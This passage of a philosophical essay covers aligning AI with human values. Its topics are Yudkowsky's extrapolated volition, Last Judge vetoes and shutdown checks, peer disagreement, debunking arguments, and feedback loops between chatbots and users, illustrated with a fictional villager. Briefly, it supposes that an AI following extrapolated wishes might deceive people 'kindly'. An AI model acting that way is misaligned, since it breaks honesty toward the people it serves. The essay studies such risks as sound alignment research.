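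Suppose the correct weight for an animal's pain, relative to an equal human pain, is 1, but people's extrapolated views vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the AI averages 10,000 independent views, the result will typically fall within about 0.002 of 0.4. Averaging a million views will bring the result even closer to 0.4, which is still 0.6 too low.

None of these measures would detect a shared prejudice that survives extrapolation. Spread would be low because everyone would predictably reach the same view, as would another run of the extrapolation. Muddle would be low because the view is consistent. Nobody would regret the view, because people regret only what their later standards condemn, and those standards would include the prejudice. Distance might have helped, but it would be low too, because people who began with the prejudice would readily agree to keep it.

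Distance would be greater if the prejudice were new. Suppose people began by caring about animals and reasoned their way out of it. Their starting selves might then need years of argument before they accepted the conclusion, and a Last Judge who still cared about animals might stop the AI. Unfortunately, people who start with a prejudice and outgrow it also end up a long way from where they began:

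| What happens to everyone during extrapolation | Spread and muddle | Distance | Later regret | Last Judge's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep a correct value | Low | Short | None | Proceed |
| They keep an old error | Low | Short | None | Proceed |
| They lose an old error | Low | Medium or long | None | Possibly stop |
| They acquire a new error | Low | Medium or long | None | Possibly stop |

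The safeguards can show whether a value has changed, but a judge who doesn't already know which values are correct can't use them to tell a correct value from an old error, or moral progress from moral decline.

The AI might introduce a shared error of its own. Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would be a person, so the AI might have to use cruder models to avoid creating people merely to make a prediction. He suspects that cruder models could bias the extrapolation systematically, or keep it from reaching some moral questions, such as which simulated minds are conscious. Those minds would be among the beings with no say in the result.

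### Should the past have a veto?

Yudkowsky imagines an American of 1800 looking at America in 2000. An abolitionist might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that the federal government had imposed its end on every state. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been wise if it led to this. A Last Judge chosen from among these people could easily veto that future.

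Yudkowsky is sure that a good future would also contain something to horrify us, because moral improvement includes changes that people don't recognise as improvements beforehand, though he doesn't claim that every horrifying change is good. In one of his cases, a future society decides to respect the wishes of infants exactly as they are, which turn out not to include growing into ordinary adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads sophisticated philosophical defences of what has happened to their children. Yudkowsky thinks the policy would be a mistake, but says that if he faced ten questions like this, he would get at least one wrong.

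Arbital illustrates the same dilemma by imagining that the ancient Greeks built the AI. If they inspect its plans, they may reject a peaceful future because it lacks glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a technical fault that turns their world into paperclips. As a compromise, the article suggests a single judge who can tell the programmers only whether to proceed. To enforce this limit, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

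Such a judge can be worth having even if most of his vetoes are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 predicted outcomes are bad. The judge stops 90 of those, but he also stops 360 of the 900 good ones, because good outcomes are often shocking. Four in five of his vetoes are mistakes, but only 10 of the 550 outcomes he approves are bad, so he has cut the risk of a bad outcome from 10% to just under 2%.

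Now suppose that the bad outcomes result from a prejudice he shares, and he stops only 5 of them. He approves 95 bad outcomes and 540 good ones, so the share of approved outcomes that are bad rises to 15%. His inspection makes things worse because he objects to progress more often than to the shared mistake. A judge is therefore most useful against technical disasters and strange new values, and can do harm when the danger is a long-standing error that the judge shares.

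After a veto, Yudkowsky would let the programmers revise the definition of extrapolation and try again, perhaps three times in all. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Suppose each new definition has a 10% chance of being good, a 20% chance of a flaw that nobody can see and a 70% chance of a flaw that the judge would catch. After one attempt, the most likely result is a harmless failure. After three, there is a 22% chance that a good definition has passed, a 44% chance that a flawed one has and a 34% chance that nothing has. After twelve, something has almost certainly passed, but it is still twice as likely to be flawed as good. Yudkowsky tells programmers to rethink their whole strategy between attempts. This would help if it made a good definition more likely, but not if they only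 learned to avoid the flaws that the judge can see.

### Repairs to the procedure

The Arbital article offers a different check for a case that also troubled Yudkowsky in 2004. In this case, 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would approve of a world in which they could own artificial minds as slaves. The project's sponsors would be horrified, but wouldn't want to seize control for themselves.

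In Arbital's scheme, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated selves can accept or reject the general result but can't amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's outlook that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. People who would have ignored everyone else's wishes have little basis for objecting when their own are ignored. If the contributors' extrapolated selves reject this second result too, the AI shuts down.

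This check is less exposed to the problem of 1800, because the contributors have also reflected. It could stop a selfish majority whose values the contributors don't share. But the AI extrapolates both groups by the same procedure, and they come from the same world. If the contributors share the majority's prejudice, they will approve it.

The scheme also needs a fair way to combine people's wishes, and a rule that seems sensible can let a cruel minority extort everyone else. Nick Bostrom had suggested a "parliamentary" approach to disagreements between moral theories, in which delegates for each theory bargain over decisions and, if bargaining fails, one delegate chosen at random decides. Thomas Cederborg showed the danger with a case in which 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer. Suppose that, for each of the others, a good future is worth 1, a future run by the cruel 1% is worth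 −100, and getting nothing is worth 0. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so the others would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise of no harm.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 addition to the Arbital article. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to implement CEV. The example also shows that the parties can settle on an outcome nearly all of them detest, so a successful bargain isn't evidence that their values agree.

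Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, were more hopeful about extrapolation and recommended it because it allows moral progress, whereas a fixed list of principles would freeze people's values at the moment the AI starts. They also thought it might resolve contradictions and bring people's values closer together. For example, if one person wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge. They listed simpler values as another possible advantage, but in Armstrong's example of cultures and freedom, simpler values were a sign of something going wrong.

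They leave open how well our values would survive an imperfect extrapolation, and single out "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. They don't say why, but an obvious worry is that the clause lets mistakes spread, as well as exposing people to critics they would otherwise avoid, as happened to the Hedda who talked to outsiders. Mistakes would spread more easily if people gained standing by holding approved opinions, and the 10,000 independent views in the animal example may then be mostly copies of a few.

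Other critics think the hardest choices come before the extrapolation starts. The builders have to decide what a model of a person needs in order to grow wiser, and what sort of world it should grow up in. If they believe in astrology, they will adjust their simulated world until the planets govern people's fortunes, because any other world would seem wrong to them. Everyone who grows up there will find astrology confirmed by long experience, and more reflection will only make them surer. A Last Judge who also believed in astrology would see nothing wrong with the result.

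### Keeping the ideal without the full extrapolation

Two papers from 2026 agree with Yudkowsky that an AI shouldn't simply serve people's present preferences, but they argue against making the AI depend on the result of a complete extrapolation.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) treats CEV as a precursor to its own proposal that AI should actively help people flourish. It doesn't assume that flourishing has a coherent end point that anyone could extrapolate. Under the proposal, many communities would decide what their own systems should aim for, with many separate centres of oversight, and revise those aims as they learn. This removes the single irrevocable decision that made a Last Judge seem necessary. One community's mistake need not become everyone's, and the others remain as examples of how to live differently. But if the valley is one of the communities,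 its AI may help its people flourish by their own standards, and the outsiders will depend on the valley's neighbours or on some wider rule for protection.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since its only test of a right answer is what idealised people would want. They propose a wider set of rules, a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no wish can override, extrapolated or not. They point out that CEV already presupposes part of this floor, because an AI must get the facts right to work out what people would want if they knew more. The rest of the floor would make a practical difference if, for example, idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, because an AI following CEV would then deceive people unless the floor prevented it.

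The floor would help with some of Hedda's errors. An accurate AI would tell her who built the road, even if she distrusted the outsiders who said so. But Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules are predictable and apply uniformly, and they say that a statute can meet this standard and still be unjust. The valley's people could be truthful, capable and scrupulous in applying their laws and still care less about an outsider's broken leg.

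Yudkowsky considered writing a bill of rights into the initial dynamic as a further safeguard, but decided against it. He expected to get at least three of ten rights wrong, and extrapolated people might then be unable to correct them. He guessed that they would adopt their own bill of rights, and then say that nobody should ever have left those rights to a vote.

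## What happens when an agent weighs other people's opinions by their causes?

Hedda's rule about interested parties is to ask why people hold an opinion before she lets it influence her. This practice is common and usually sensible. We trust a mechanic less if he earns a commission on new brakes, and we count a rumour only once if two neighbours heard it from the same cousin. The second Hedda protected her mistake by following this same practice.

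### Why causes matter

An opinion is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to hold it if the claim were false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence (one species of baobab does grow there). But the pill would have worked wherever baobabs grew, so holding the belief no longer gives you any reason to think it true.

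Agreement is much stronger evidence when people judge independently. If each person is right 70% of the time, each independent yes multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 70/30, or 7/3. Ten independent yeses multiply the odds by about 4,800, but ten copies of one opinion multiply them by only 7/3.

Even a slight suspicion that opinions share a cause can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten neighbours attended a school that drilled one answer into its pupils, with the right and wrong answers equally likely, and a 99% chance that they judged independently. Ten independent judges would all choose the right answer only about 3% of the time, so their agreement makes it more likely that they attended the school. The agreement then multiplies the odds that their answer is right by about 6.6, instead of 4,800. If the chance of the school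 is 10%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Hedda would therefore be right to ask why her neighbours agree.

This test needs care when applied to morality, because many realists think that basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. If they're right, it makes little sense to ask what outsiders would have said if their pain had counted for less. Hedda can instead ask how likely outsiders would be to say what they do, given each answer she considers possible. A subjectivist can ask the same question about what Hedda would value after ideal reflection. What outsiders say may be good evidence about that, because they know things about her, and about lying by the road with a broken leg, that an ideal Hedda would also know.

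### How suspicion can seal an error

Hedda asks ten people about her view that outsiders' pain counts for less. Three neighbours agree and seven outsiders disagree. If each is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, three of the outsiders' opinions cancel out the neighbours' three, and the other four multiply the odds for her view by (3/7)⁴, or about 0.03. If she started at even odds, she should now give her view about a 3% chance. But if she attributes all seven outsiders' opinions to bias and ignores them, only the neighbours' opinions count. Her odds are then 12.7 to 1, and she is 93% confident.

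She may then use this confidence to check her explanation. While she was undecided, she would have given seven honest and competent people about a 4% chance of all disagreeing with her. At 93% confidence, she gives them about a 0.6% chance. Honest disagreement now looks much less likely, so bias looks like a better explanation. But she reached 93% only by assuming that the outsiders were biased, and she will be more suspicious of the next seven she meets.

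The suspicion is not foolish in itself. Before asking anyone, Hedda might reasonably have thought there was a 10% chance that the outsiders would all give the answer that suited them, whatever the truth. Seven matching answers make that more likely, and a correct calculation then favours her view by 7.3 to 1. However, her neighbours all learned from the same elders, so she should consider whether they too would have given the same answer whatever the truth:

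| How Hedda treats the ten opinions | Her odds are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All ten people judged independently | 0.03 |
| The outsiders are certainly biased and the neighbours are independent | 12.7 |
| 10% chance that the outsiders share a fixed answer | 7.3 |
| 10% chance of a fixed answer in each group | 1.9 |
| 10% chance for the outsiders and 50% for the neighbours | 0.75 |

The same ten opinions can support either conclusion, depending on whom she suspects and how strongly.

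C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two ways in which a community can lose touch with other views. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, often by accident, while people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust it. Meeting outsiders can end a bubble but may make an echo chamber worse, because members expect outsiders to attack their views and take each attack as confirmation. The flood that closed Hedda's road put her in a bubble, which could have ended when the road reopened, but her rule about testimony keeps her in something closer to an echo chamber.

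Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes how a single speaker can produce this effect. Suppose an elder tells Hedda that outsiders will one day weep and say their injuries matter as much as hers. If she has good reason to trust him, she also has reason to think he has already taken their tears into account. So when she meets a weeping outsider, she sees no need to change her mind, and she may even admire the elder's foresight. But his prediction should raise her trust in him only to the extent that a mistaken elder would have been less likely to make it, and anyone could have predicted that injured people would ask for help.

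Hedda can't avoid the problem by ignoring all such warnings. Begby accepts that they have honest uses, such as when a doctor tells a patient about a false rumour she is likely to hear. A warning can help or harm Hedda, depending on whether the speaker deserves her trust, and in the valley she has always trusted the elders.

### How much should an equal's disagreement count?

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a rule that seems to forbid Hedda's uneven counting. You and a friend watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won, though beforehand you considered her as good a judge of races as you are. Elga says that you should think each of you equally likely to be right. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in yourself whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could be almost certain that you had the better record, without checking any results.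 It would be absurd to conclude from the disagreements alone that you were the better judge.

To use the rule, you have to decide who counts as an equal. Under Elga's full version, you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and estimate how likely you would be to be right if a disagreement of this kind arose. That estimate can depend on the details of the disagreement. If you and a friend each work out the shares of a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you may trust your own answer more, because even before doing the sum you would have said that an answer that struck you as absurd was probably wrong.

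Elga thinks most moral and political disputes differ from horse races. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so the rule doesn't require her to treat Beth as an equal. Without this difference, Elga's rule would seem to require people to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial.

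But it also gives Hedda a way to dismiss the outsiders. They disagree with her about who built the road, what neighbours owe each other and whose word to trust, so by her standards they have a poor record. Elga accepts that if someone has been wrong often enough about related matters, their disagreement should make you more confident. If Hedda thinks outsiders get such questions wrong 70% of the time, each objection multiplies the odds for her view by 7/3.

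One objection is that this amounts to listening only to people who already agree with you. Elga replies that everyone should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the rule covers only how much the bare fact of disagreement should move them. He adds that people rarely agree with their own side about everything, so most of us know someone whose judgement we respect but who disagrees with us on the question at hand. That fairly describes a university or a large town, but in the valley nearly everyone whose judgement Hedda respects agrees with her about outsiders.

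Ann might instead treat the whole group of questions as one large dispute and set aside her views on all of them. Elga thinks too little of her outlook would then remain for there to be any fact about how far she trusted Beth, and his rule would yield no answer. Hedda would be in the same position, and would have no new reason to change her mind.

The rule could even hold back the first Hedda. Elga says that if 99 people you count as equals have considered a question independently, their opinions should swamp yours. The first Hedda has many neighbours whose judgement she respects, and nearly all of them think she is wrong about outsiders. To resist them, she has to notice that they didn't reach their opinions independently.

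### Leaving out the disputed reasoning

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the principle behind such rules Independence. Under this principle, you should decide how far to trust someone's opinion on a question without relying on the reasoning behind your own. This blocks the obviously bad argument "She disagrees with me, but I'm right, so she's wrong and I can ignore her." You may still use facts about how you reasoned, such as having checked a sum several times with a calculator. You may also use your knowledge that you aren't joking or drunk, since you may be less sure that your friend isn't.

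A strict version of Independence would force you to defer to people who are badly mistaken. Christensen imagines a man in an aluminium-foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his breakfast waffle and told him that almost everyone is deluded. He disputes nearly everything you believe, including that you are sane. If you set all of that aside, you have no way to show that you are more reliable than he is. If a rule told you to move towards his view unless you could show that, you would have to doubt almost everything.

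Christensen therefore prefers a rule that you revise your opinion only as far as you have independent reason to trust the other person. You have a lot of reason to trust a friend who has always been good at arithmetic, and very little to trust the man in the hat. As a disagreement spreads to more subjects, you have fewer undisputed beliefs to use in assessing the other person's opinion, and so less reason to revise yours.

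Christensen counts this as an advantage, and it is one in the case of the man in the hat. But an error can also spread. Suppose Hedda is at first mistaken only about outsiders' pain, and still thinks outsiders are honest and sensible. Their disagreement gives her a strong reason to reconsider. If she later comes to doubt their honesty, their history and their motives as well, their disagreement gives her much less reason to reconsider, although she is now mistaken about more. The stricter rule would make her revise her view, but it would also make an abolitionist revise hers when she met a town full of slaveholders with a well-developed theory. A rule based only on how far two people disagree treats these cases the same way.

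Repeated disagreement can even restore a person's confidence. In another of Christensen's examples, 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of things and the other 1% are right about only 1%. You are sure yours is one of the good ones. A stranger's almanac contradicts it on a yes-or-no question, and your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If his almanac contradicts yours on a second question, your confidence in the first answer should rise to 93%, and after a third contradiction it should pass 99%. Two good almanacs rarely disagree so often, so his is probably a bad one.

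The arithmetic works only if you are sure that your own almanac is good. If you had picked both almanacs from the same shelf, their disagreements would show that one was probably bad, but not which one. Hedda got hers from the valley, which outsiders say prints bad ones. Christensen's example also works best when the disputed claims have little to do with one another. Hedda's disagreements with outsiders are closely connected, so a dozen of them may provide little more evidence than one.

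Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks that Independence is false. In his example, you have moved into Adams's old flat. Priscilla, who sorts letters at the post office, believes that Adams still lives there because so many letters arrive for Adams. You know that Adams has moved out because you live there now. Under Independence, you can't use your reasons for believing this when you assess Priscilla's opinion. Lord imagines a referee who lets you say that you have more evidence than Priscilla but blows a whistle as soon as you start to list it. He thinks the principle could at most apply between people who have the same evidence and consider each other equally reliable, and he doubts that it holds even there.

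Hedda might welcome this, since it seems to let her use her own reasons against the outsiders. But in her dispute, the outsiders are closer to the facts than she is. They know what happens to injured people on the road and what the injuries are like.

It is also unclear what people must set aside under the principle. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either an episode of thinking or a type of reasoning. If Hedda must set aside only the episode, she can repeat the same argument tomorrow and count it as fresh support. But if she must set aside the type, she may lose ideas about loyalty and fairness that she needs to assess anyone.

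### Born on the right side of the pass

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, begins with what people can consistently believe about the origins of their priors. Two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and they attribute the disagreement to different priors. Suppose one astronomer's prior makes an infinite universe 80% likely and the other's makes it 20% likely.

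Hanson has each of them imagine a position from which she doesn't yet know which prior she will get. He calls the probabilities she would assign there her pre-prior. He then requires her actual prior to match what she would believe if she began with the pre-prior and learned which priors everyone had received. If q is her pre-prior, p is her prior and E is any claim about the world, then

q(E | the priors everyone received) = p(E).

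Suppose the first astronomer thinks she got her prior through ordinary genetic inheritance, which was just as likely to give each astronomer the other's prior, whatever the size of the universe. Learning that she got the 80% prior then gives her no evidence about the universe. She should end up with the same probability as if she had got the 20% prior, but Hanson's condition requires 80% in one case and 20% in the other, so she can't meet both requirements.

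To keep her prior, she has to think that it tracks the truth. If her pre-prior gave even odds on whether the universe is infinite and on which of the two priors she would get, she must believe that she was four times as likely to get the 80% prior in an infinite universe as in a finite one. She must also believe that her colleague's prior tells her nothing more about the universe once she knows her own. Genes don't work like that, and Hanson makes a similar point about culture. Children mostly copy the adults around them, and we have little reason to think that some children are much better than others at picking out the true parts.

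If someone had carried Hedda over the pass as a baby, she would probably have grown up believing that everyone's pain counts equally. So she can't justify keeping the valley's view by calling it her prior, unless she thinks that babies are more likely to be born where people have the right morals.

However, she can't learn from Hanson's argument what to believe instead. It requires people who agree about where their priors came from to have the same prior, but they could all adopt a bad one. Hanson also allows that a prior may depend on attitudes typical of the whole species. If all humans started out giving animals' pain too little weight, there would be no difference in their priors to explain.

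People also dispute Hanson's requirement itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes the argument seriously but says it "is not clearly right". In a discussion of *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, one reader said that if he had been born in the Dark Ages, he would have had much less rational beliefs, and that this other version of him would simply have been mistaken. Hanson replied that someone who thinks this way doesn't meet his condition, and that he was mainly concerned with sane people who regard one another as sane. Hedda can avoid the requirement in the same way, by saying that if she had grown up over the pass, she would have been badly brought up. An abolitionist could correctly say the same about a childhood on a plantation.

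### Turning the question on oneself

If Hedda asks what caused the outsiders' opinions, she should also ask what caused hers. A debunking explanation identifies a cause of an opinion that gives reason to doubt the opinion tracks the truth. The best-known examples in ethics appeal to evolution. According to Dale and Saad, Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has significantly shaped our values, and that we have no reason to think knowing the moral truth helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, our values are then very unlikely to match it.

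Other philosophers challenge particular values. François Jaquet argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, and that this makes the preference unjustified. Hedda's view of outsiders looks even easier to challenge in this way, because groups that looked after their own members could have done well whether or not anyone else's pain mattered.

As with the baobab pill, this explanation would take away some of Hedda's reasons without showing that her view is false. That might still be enough if her sympathy for the pedlar survives. But her sympathy has an evolutionary history too, perhaps in the care that parents give their young. If she distrusts every value with an evolutionary explanation, she will have little left to judge anything by. Dale and Saad note that choosing a better standard wouldn't help, because that choice would rest on another value judgement that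 the same argument puts in doubt.

Hedda might also reject too many of her values without rejecting all of them. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns from Jaquet's argument to distrust tribal feelings, and then discards the belief that friends and family matter. Hedda could make the same mistake and give up her loyalty to her neighbours along with her indifference to outsiders. Alternatively, she could look for debunking explanations only of the values she would like to lose, in which case the method would give her whatever result she wanted.

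Dale and Saad think that debunking can count against a moral belief even if subjectivism is true. Subjectivists may think they are unaffected, because if people's attitudes determine what matters, the causes of those attitudes can't make them miss an independent truth. Similarly, nobody refutes a rule of etiquette by showing that custom produced it, because custom is what makes it a rule of etiquette. But suppose the moral truth is whatever a person would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If learning how evolution produced this belief would lead her to give it up during that reflection, then evidence about its evolutionary origins is evidence against it.

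So if ideal reflection would lead Hedda to drop the valley's view once she knew where it came from, she has a reason to doubt it now. But as with the flood, this holds only if she disowns the cause, and the second Hedda may be pleased that her ancestors looked after their own people.

Dale and Saad suggest using debunking explanations to filter the preferences that an AI serves. For example, designers might leave out people whose preferences depend thoroughly on discredited beliefs about who belongs to the group. Debunking could also give a reason to doubt an exclusion, for instance if people wanted to exclude artificial minds only because of a bias that suited life among early humans. If the valley's people used the same filter, however, they would probably exclude the outsiders, because the outsiders obviously stand to gain.

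Social life can distort moral opinion as much as evolution does. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* and worries that competition for status drives most people's moral opinions. On this view, people adopt the opinions their group rewards, and they punish those who disagree. Few are trying to find out what is right. Giving such people more time and intelligence might only make the competition fiercer.

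Competition for status doesn't always lead people away from the truth. Mathematicians, for example, mostly win status with proofs that other mathematicians can check. The effect depends on whether the rewards would have gone to a different opinion if the truth had been different. In the valley, people gain status by being loyal, and the elders would praise Hedda's view of outsiders whether or not it was correct.

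In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed building this kind of self-examination into a machine. Under what he called causal validity semantics, an AI would regard its goals as the result of a chain of causes that ran through its programmers, and would ask whether those causes were of the right kind. If a programmer mistyped something, the AI should correct the resulting goal instead of defending it. This would be an improvement on an agent that protects whatever goals it has, because discovering where an error came from would give the AI a reason to correct it.

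The typing slip is an easy case because everybody agrees it is a bad way to acquire a goal. An upbringing is harder to classify. If the valley's people built the AI, they would probably tell it that the elders' teaching is a good cause of opinions and that outsiders' pleading is a bad one. The AI could ask where that advice came from, but it would need some standard for judging the answer.

### Opinions the agent caused

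Suppose Hedda teaches her nephew that outsiders' pain counts for less. Ten years later he tells her that he has thought about it and agrees. He might well have agreed whatever the truth was, because she had taught him. If his agreement makes her surer, and her confidence then makes him surer, they can both become very confident without learning anything new.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this kind of loop between people and language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A language model learns opinions from what people write and repeats them to its users. The users treat the model as an independent source and become more confident, and the next model learns from what they write.

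In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. They all keep taking independent measurements, which are accurate on average. In each round, the adviser combines everyone's current beliefs with its own measurements and announces the result, and the people combine this with theirs. The adviser gives each person's belief a fraction λ₁ of the weight the person claims for it, and each person gives the adviser's belief a fraction λ₂. Nobody subtracts the part of the announcement that came from their own earlier reports. Each time old evidence goes from the people to the adviser and back, its weight is therefore multiplied by

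g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If g is less than 1, each repetition counts for less than the one before. With g = 0.9, the group ends up counting each measurement 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. This makes people too confident, but new measurements keep coming in, so their beliefs still approach the truth. If g is greater than 1, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives. With g = 1.1, about 60% of the final belief comes from the first ten trips round the loop, however long the process continues. The group becomes ever more certain of a value that is almost sure to be wrong. This requires little trust. With 100 people, it happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

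"Wrong" here means only that the final value isn't exactly right. With 100 people, g = 1.1, equally accurate measurements and the same level of trust in both directions, the final error is typically about 2% of the error in a single measurement, because the early errors mostly cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so if all the early measurements leaned in the same direction, as the valley's opinions about outsiders do, the loop would preserve much of that error even after people began measuring accurately.

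Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop by having a small language model play 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The simulated people consulted an apparent expert that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation included no new outside evidence, so nothing could have corrected the group. Real people also may not defer to an authority as readily as a language model told to trust it.

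The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between some 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and early 2024, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after such changes, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred.

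A loss of variety also isn't always bad. If the whole valley came to accept that outsiders feel pain as sharply as anyone, its opinions would be less varied but more accurate. The conversations record which ideas people wrote about, but they can't show whether those people were converging on a mistake.

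## Should an agent act now on the values it expects to reach?

Hedda comes across an outsider with a broken leg. She suspects that his pain matters as much as a neighbour's, but she hasn't made up her mind and plans to spend the winter reading the arguments. If she already expects them to convince her by spring, it seems odd to walk past him now. She can weigh the opinion she expects to hold in spring as she would an adviser's, but her own choice of reading will shape that opinion.

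### An average of future opinions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases in 1984 and defended a more general version in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Under his reflection principle, a person's present credence (her confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1) should equal the average of the credences she may have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The principle covers any change of opinion, such as changing her mind tomorrow about the weather.

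Suppose Hedda has a credence of 0.6 that outsiders' pain counts equally. She thinks there is a 70% chance that her winter's reading will bring her to 0.9 and a 30% chance that it will bring her to 0.4. Her expected future credence is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

She can't consistently stay at 0.6, trust the reading and keep this forecast. She could move to 0.75 now. She could decide she was wrong about where the reading will lead, since a 40% chance of reaching 0.9 would fit her present credence. Or she could admit she doesn't fully trust the reading. If she would trust a result of 0.4 completely, staying at 0.6 commits her to thinking the claim is only about 69% likely to be true if she ends up at 0.9.

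The difference could determine whether she stops to help the man on the road. Suppose the burden on her of helping would be 0.7 times the benefit to him if his pain counts as much as hers, and the only alternative she considers is that his pain doesn't count at all. If she multiplies that benefit by her credence that his pain counts as much as hers, she should walk on at a credence of 0.6 and stop at 0.75.

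Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a betting argument. If bets on moral claims could be settled, a trader could buy a ticket from Hedda today for 69 cents that pays a dollar if outsiders' pain counts equally. She would refund him if her confidence in that claim didn't reach 0.9. If it did, she would willingly buy the ticket back for 90 cents. By adding a side bet on whether she reaches 0.9, also at odds she considers fair, the trader can make 15 cents whatever happens.

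By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the principle on bets. He imagined a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and then follows a manual to update his forecast overnight. Whatever data come in, following the manual will lead him to announce less than 20% by morning. Something is wrong with either the forecast or the manual, and we can see this without betting against him. The evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one.

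A one-sided process can produce this kind of mismatch. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone who is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will notice and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will fail to update, and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, though her present credence is 0.5. Hedda's reading would have the same fault if she noticed every argument for equality that succeeded but didn't notice when one she had expected to succeed failed. She would then expect to drift towards equality even if the arguments on both sides were equally good. The Martingale Score measures this kind of predictable drift.

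Zollman and Dorst don't think every such mismatch is irrational. The person with the coin could work out that it landed tails from the fact that she is still unsure, but only if she can tell that she is still unsure. People sometimes can't tell how confident they are, and they don't always act on the confidence they have. They argue that whether a person with those limits is irrational depends on how her limits work.

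### When a later self is a bad guide

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the unrestricted reflection principle implausible. David Christensen gave one of the best-known counterexamples in 1991. In it, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take it tonight, the principle requires you to be 99% confident now, even though taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

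Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six kinds, which include forgetting, misleading evidence and changes in standards. Briggs then restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will respond to them as they now think they should. Almost nobody is certain of that, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else. If r is the credence you may have later and D is how far you expect r to exceed what your evidence will then support, your credence in the claim, supposing that you reach r, should be

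r − D.

Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he says. If he doesn't know, he will guess. When he says "heads", the chance of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because half of his guesses are right. So D is 0.05, and you should give heads a credence of 0.95 on the supposition that he will convince you of it.

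The case most like Hedda's is that of an agnostic who could enrol at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. She expects to be 90% confident that God exists if she enrols. Briggs gives three ways to understand this expectation. She may think the university would ruin her judgement, in which case her later belief is no evidence. She may think it would teach her to recognise evidence she now misses, in which case she should defer to her later self. Or she may think it would do some of both.

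Suppose Hedda has a credence of 0.6 that outsiders' pain counts equally, and expects that spending the winter over the pass would raise it to 0.9. If she thinks living there would educate her, D is 0 and she should defer completely to her later view. If she thinks it would only make her sentimental, D is 0.3 and her forecast gives her no reason to move from 0.6. If she thinks the two are equally likely, and that finding herself at 0.9 wouldn't show which had happened, D is 0.15 and her credence in the claim, supposing she comes back at 0.9, should be 0.75.

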